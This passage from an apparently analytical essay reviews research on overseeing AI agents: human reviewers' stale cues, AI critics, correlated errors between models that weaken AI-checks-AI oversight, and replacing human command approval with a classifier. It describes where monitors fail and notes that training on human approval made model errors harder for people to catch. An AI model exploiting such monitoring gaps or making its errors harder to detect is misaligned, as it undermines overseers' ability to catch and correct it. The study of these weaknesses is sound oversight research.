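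With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Still, a display that saves time and raises confidence could lead people to check less carefully even as it corrects outdated cues. Showing assumptions seems worth keeping, but letting the agent mark its own work as complete is harder to defend.

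### Updates that keep old knowledge useful

Another approach is to update the model in ways that keep the supervisor's knowledge valid. The assembly-line game gave good evidence for such compatible updates, but only with a simple, invented AI.

Only part of this test has been run on language models. *MUSCLE* and the comparison by Sheng and Lu examine how a model's answers change in an update, but neither measured whether people supervise a compatible model better. Compatibility could also limit a model's improvement if developers preserved old mistakes just to keep them familiar. A sensible compromise would be to avoid new errors in the kinds of work that users have stopped checking and to fix old errors wherever possible.

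Developers could instead publish a note on how a new model's errors differ from the old one's, though this is still mainly a proposal. A reviewer would learn more from examples of tasks that the old model handled and the new one fails than from a compatibility score. These failures are hard to predict, so someone would have to run both versions on the same tasks to find them. A team could do this with its own past work if it had saved the tasks and knew the right answers.

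It is unclear whether reviewers would benefit. A checklist added little in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, but feedback on earlier solutions seemed to help people in the coding experiment. When a new model arrives, a trial could give half of a group the note and the other half a general reminder to be careful, then plant the same errors in the work both halves review. If the note helped and the reminder did not, stale cues were probably a larger problem than lack of care.

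### AI critics

Another model might find errors that people can't. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes an early version of this approach. The researchers trained a model to criticize code, partly on programs in which people had planted bugs. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

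Models have since improved so much that it is often hard to find errors they can't catch. The first set of planted errors in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* was too easy to be a useful test. However, that benchmark does not count false alarms, so a critic that objects to everything would do very well on it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) has a better design because its AI reviewers read a clean copy of each paper as well as copies containing errors, 357 in all, which range from subtle to blatant.

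A critic can make up for stale cues by pointing out problems the reviewer would not have thought to look for. It can also cause relaxed attention, if people stop reading whatever it has not flagged. Suppose a reviewer alone catches 30% of errors, a critic catches 50%, and they miss errors independently. Together they catch 65%. If the reviewer comes to rely on the critic and their own detection rate falls to 5%, the pair still catches about 53%. With a critic that catches only 20%, the same drop leaves the pair catching 24%, less than the reviewer caught alone.

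### Whether models share blind spots

These calculations assume that the critic, the reviewer and the author model make mistakes for unrelated reasons. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) argues that models increasingly make the same mistakes. If so, an AI critic could be worst at catching the errors that the author model makes.

Simply counting how often two models agree won't show this, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. The paper's measure, called CAPA, corrects for accuracy:

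CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose each model gets 90% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 81% and pick the same wrong option on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 90%, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A score of 0 means their mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means they always agree. CAPA treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which an older measure did not. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

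Goel and colleagues compared more than 100 open models and found that the more capable a model was, the more it resembled other developers' models of about the same ability. Models acting as judges also favoured models that resembled them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure of similarity, which was how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It also found more overlap among accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer.

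This complicates plans to have one strong model check another, although some of the overlap may come from the questions. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, many models will choose it, while weaker models may give more varied wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that it treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to being right.

The same difficulty arises in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. If their errors are about equally large, averaging the three models' forecasts is only as good as averaging those of 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But both models and people will be wrong together when an event surprises everyone, so a fair comparison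 would need people answering the same questions.

The best counter-evidence comes from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, which found that different models were "surprisingly uncorrelated" in the planted errors they caught. The type of task may explain the difference in results. Every model chooses from the same few options on a multiple-choice question, but a model reviewing a long paper first has to find the problem, and different models may find different ones. Checking an agent's work is more like reviewing a paper, so using several different models as critics could be worthwhile even if they would make similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions.

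Mixing models helps most if someone measures how often they make the same errors instead of assuming that models from different developers err independently. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families judged better than one large model on several benchmarks, but it warns that models from different developers may still fail in the same ways. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports shared errors among AI judges, including leading models, and proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to err together. For example, if eight of ten judges prefer an answer but three of the eight share a blind spot, those three votes are weaker evidence than three independent ones.

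People are not always an independent check either. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, training on human approval made a model's errors harder for people to catch. A person adds most by catching errors that the critics miss, which can be valuable even if the person catches fewer errors in total than the critics do.

### Leaving approval to a machine

Sometimes the best remedy for poor human checking is to automate it. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its August test, and human testers refused under 14%. If both had checked each command and their errors were independent, about 9.5% of the dangerous commands would have got through, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. Few people would answer a prompt for every command for such a small improvement.

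A careful supervisor who caught 80% of what the classifier missed would cut the share that got through from 11% to about 2%. Replacing human approval with the classifier is therefore an improvement where people approve by reflex, but could be a serious loss where they check carefully. An organisation can find out which kind of supervisors it has by testing them and the classifier on the same planted errors. It should also count how much harmless work each one blocks.

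People can stop approving routine actions and still oversee a system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or stops a single output, from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews results over many tasks and changes the system or how people use it. It adds a third layer for enforcing laws and contracts. A developer who stops approving commands could spend the time reading a random sample of finished work, tracing errors that earlier checks missed, and deciding which actions the agent may take. The framework warns against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it, and showing someone an approval prompt hundreds of times a day comes close to that.

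Some decisions should stay with a person even if a machine detects errors better, because they depend on what the person wants. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation. Most participants never learned that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state. No critic could have known which answer was right without asking them. People also often change their minds after seeing a first result, so agreeing on the goal at the start is not enough. Irreversible actions, such as making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file, also deserve a separate decision. They are probably rare enough for people to read each request.

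An automated approver also needs continued testing, because its detection rate applies only to the kinds of errors in the test, and a stronger agent may make different ones. Boredom doesn't affect a classifier, but it can rely on outdated cues, as Anthropic's monitor apparently did with Mythos 5, so it needs to be tested on new planted errors whenever the agent changes.
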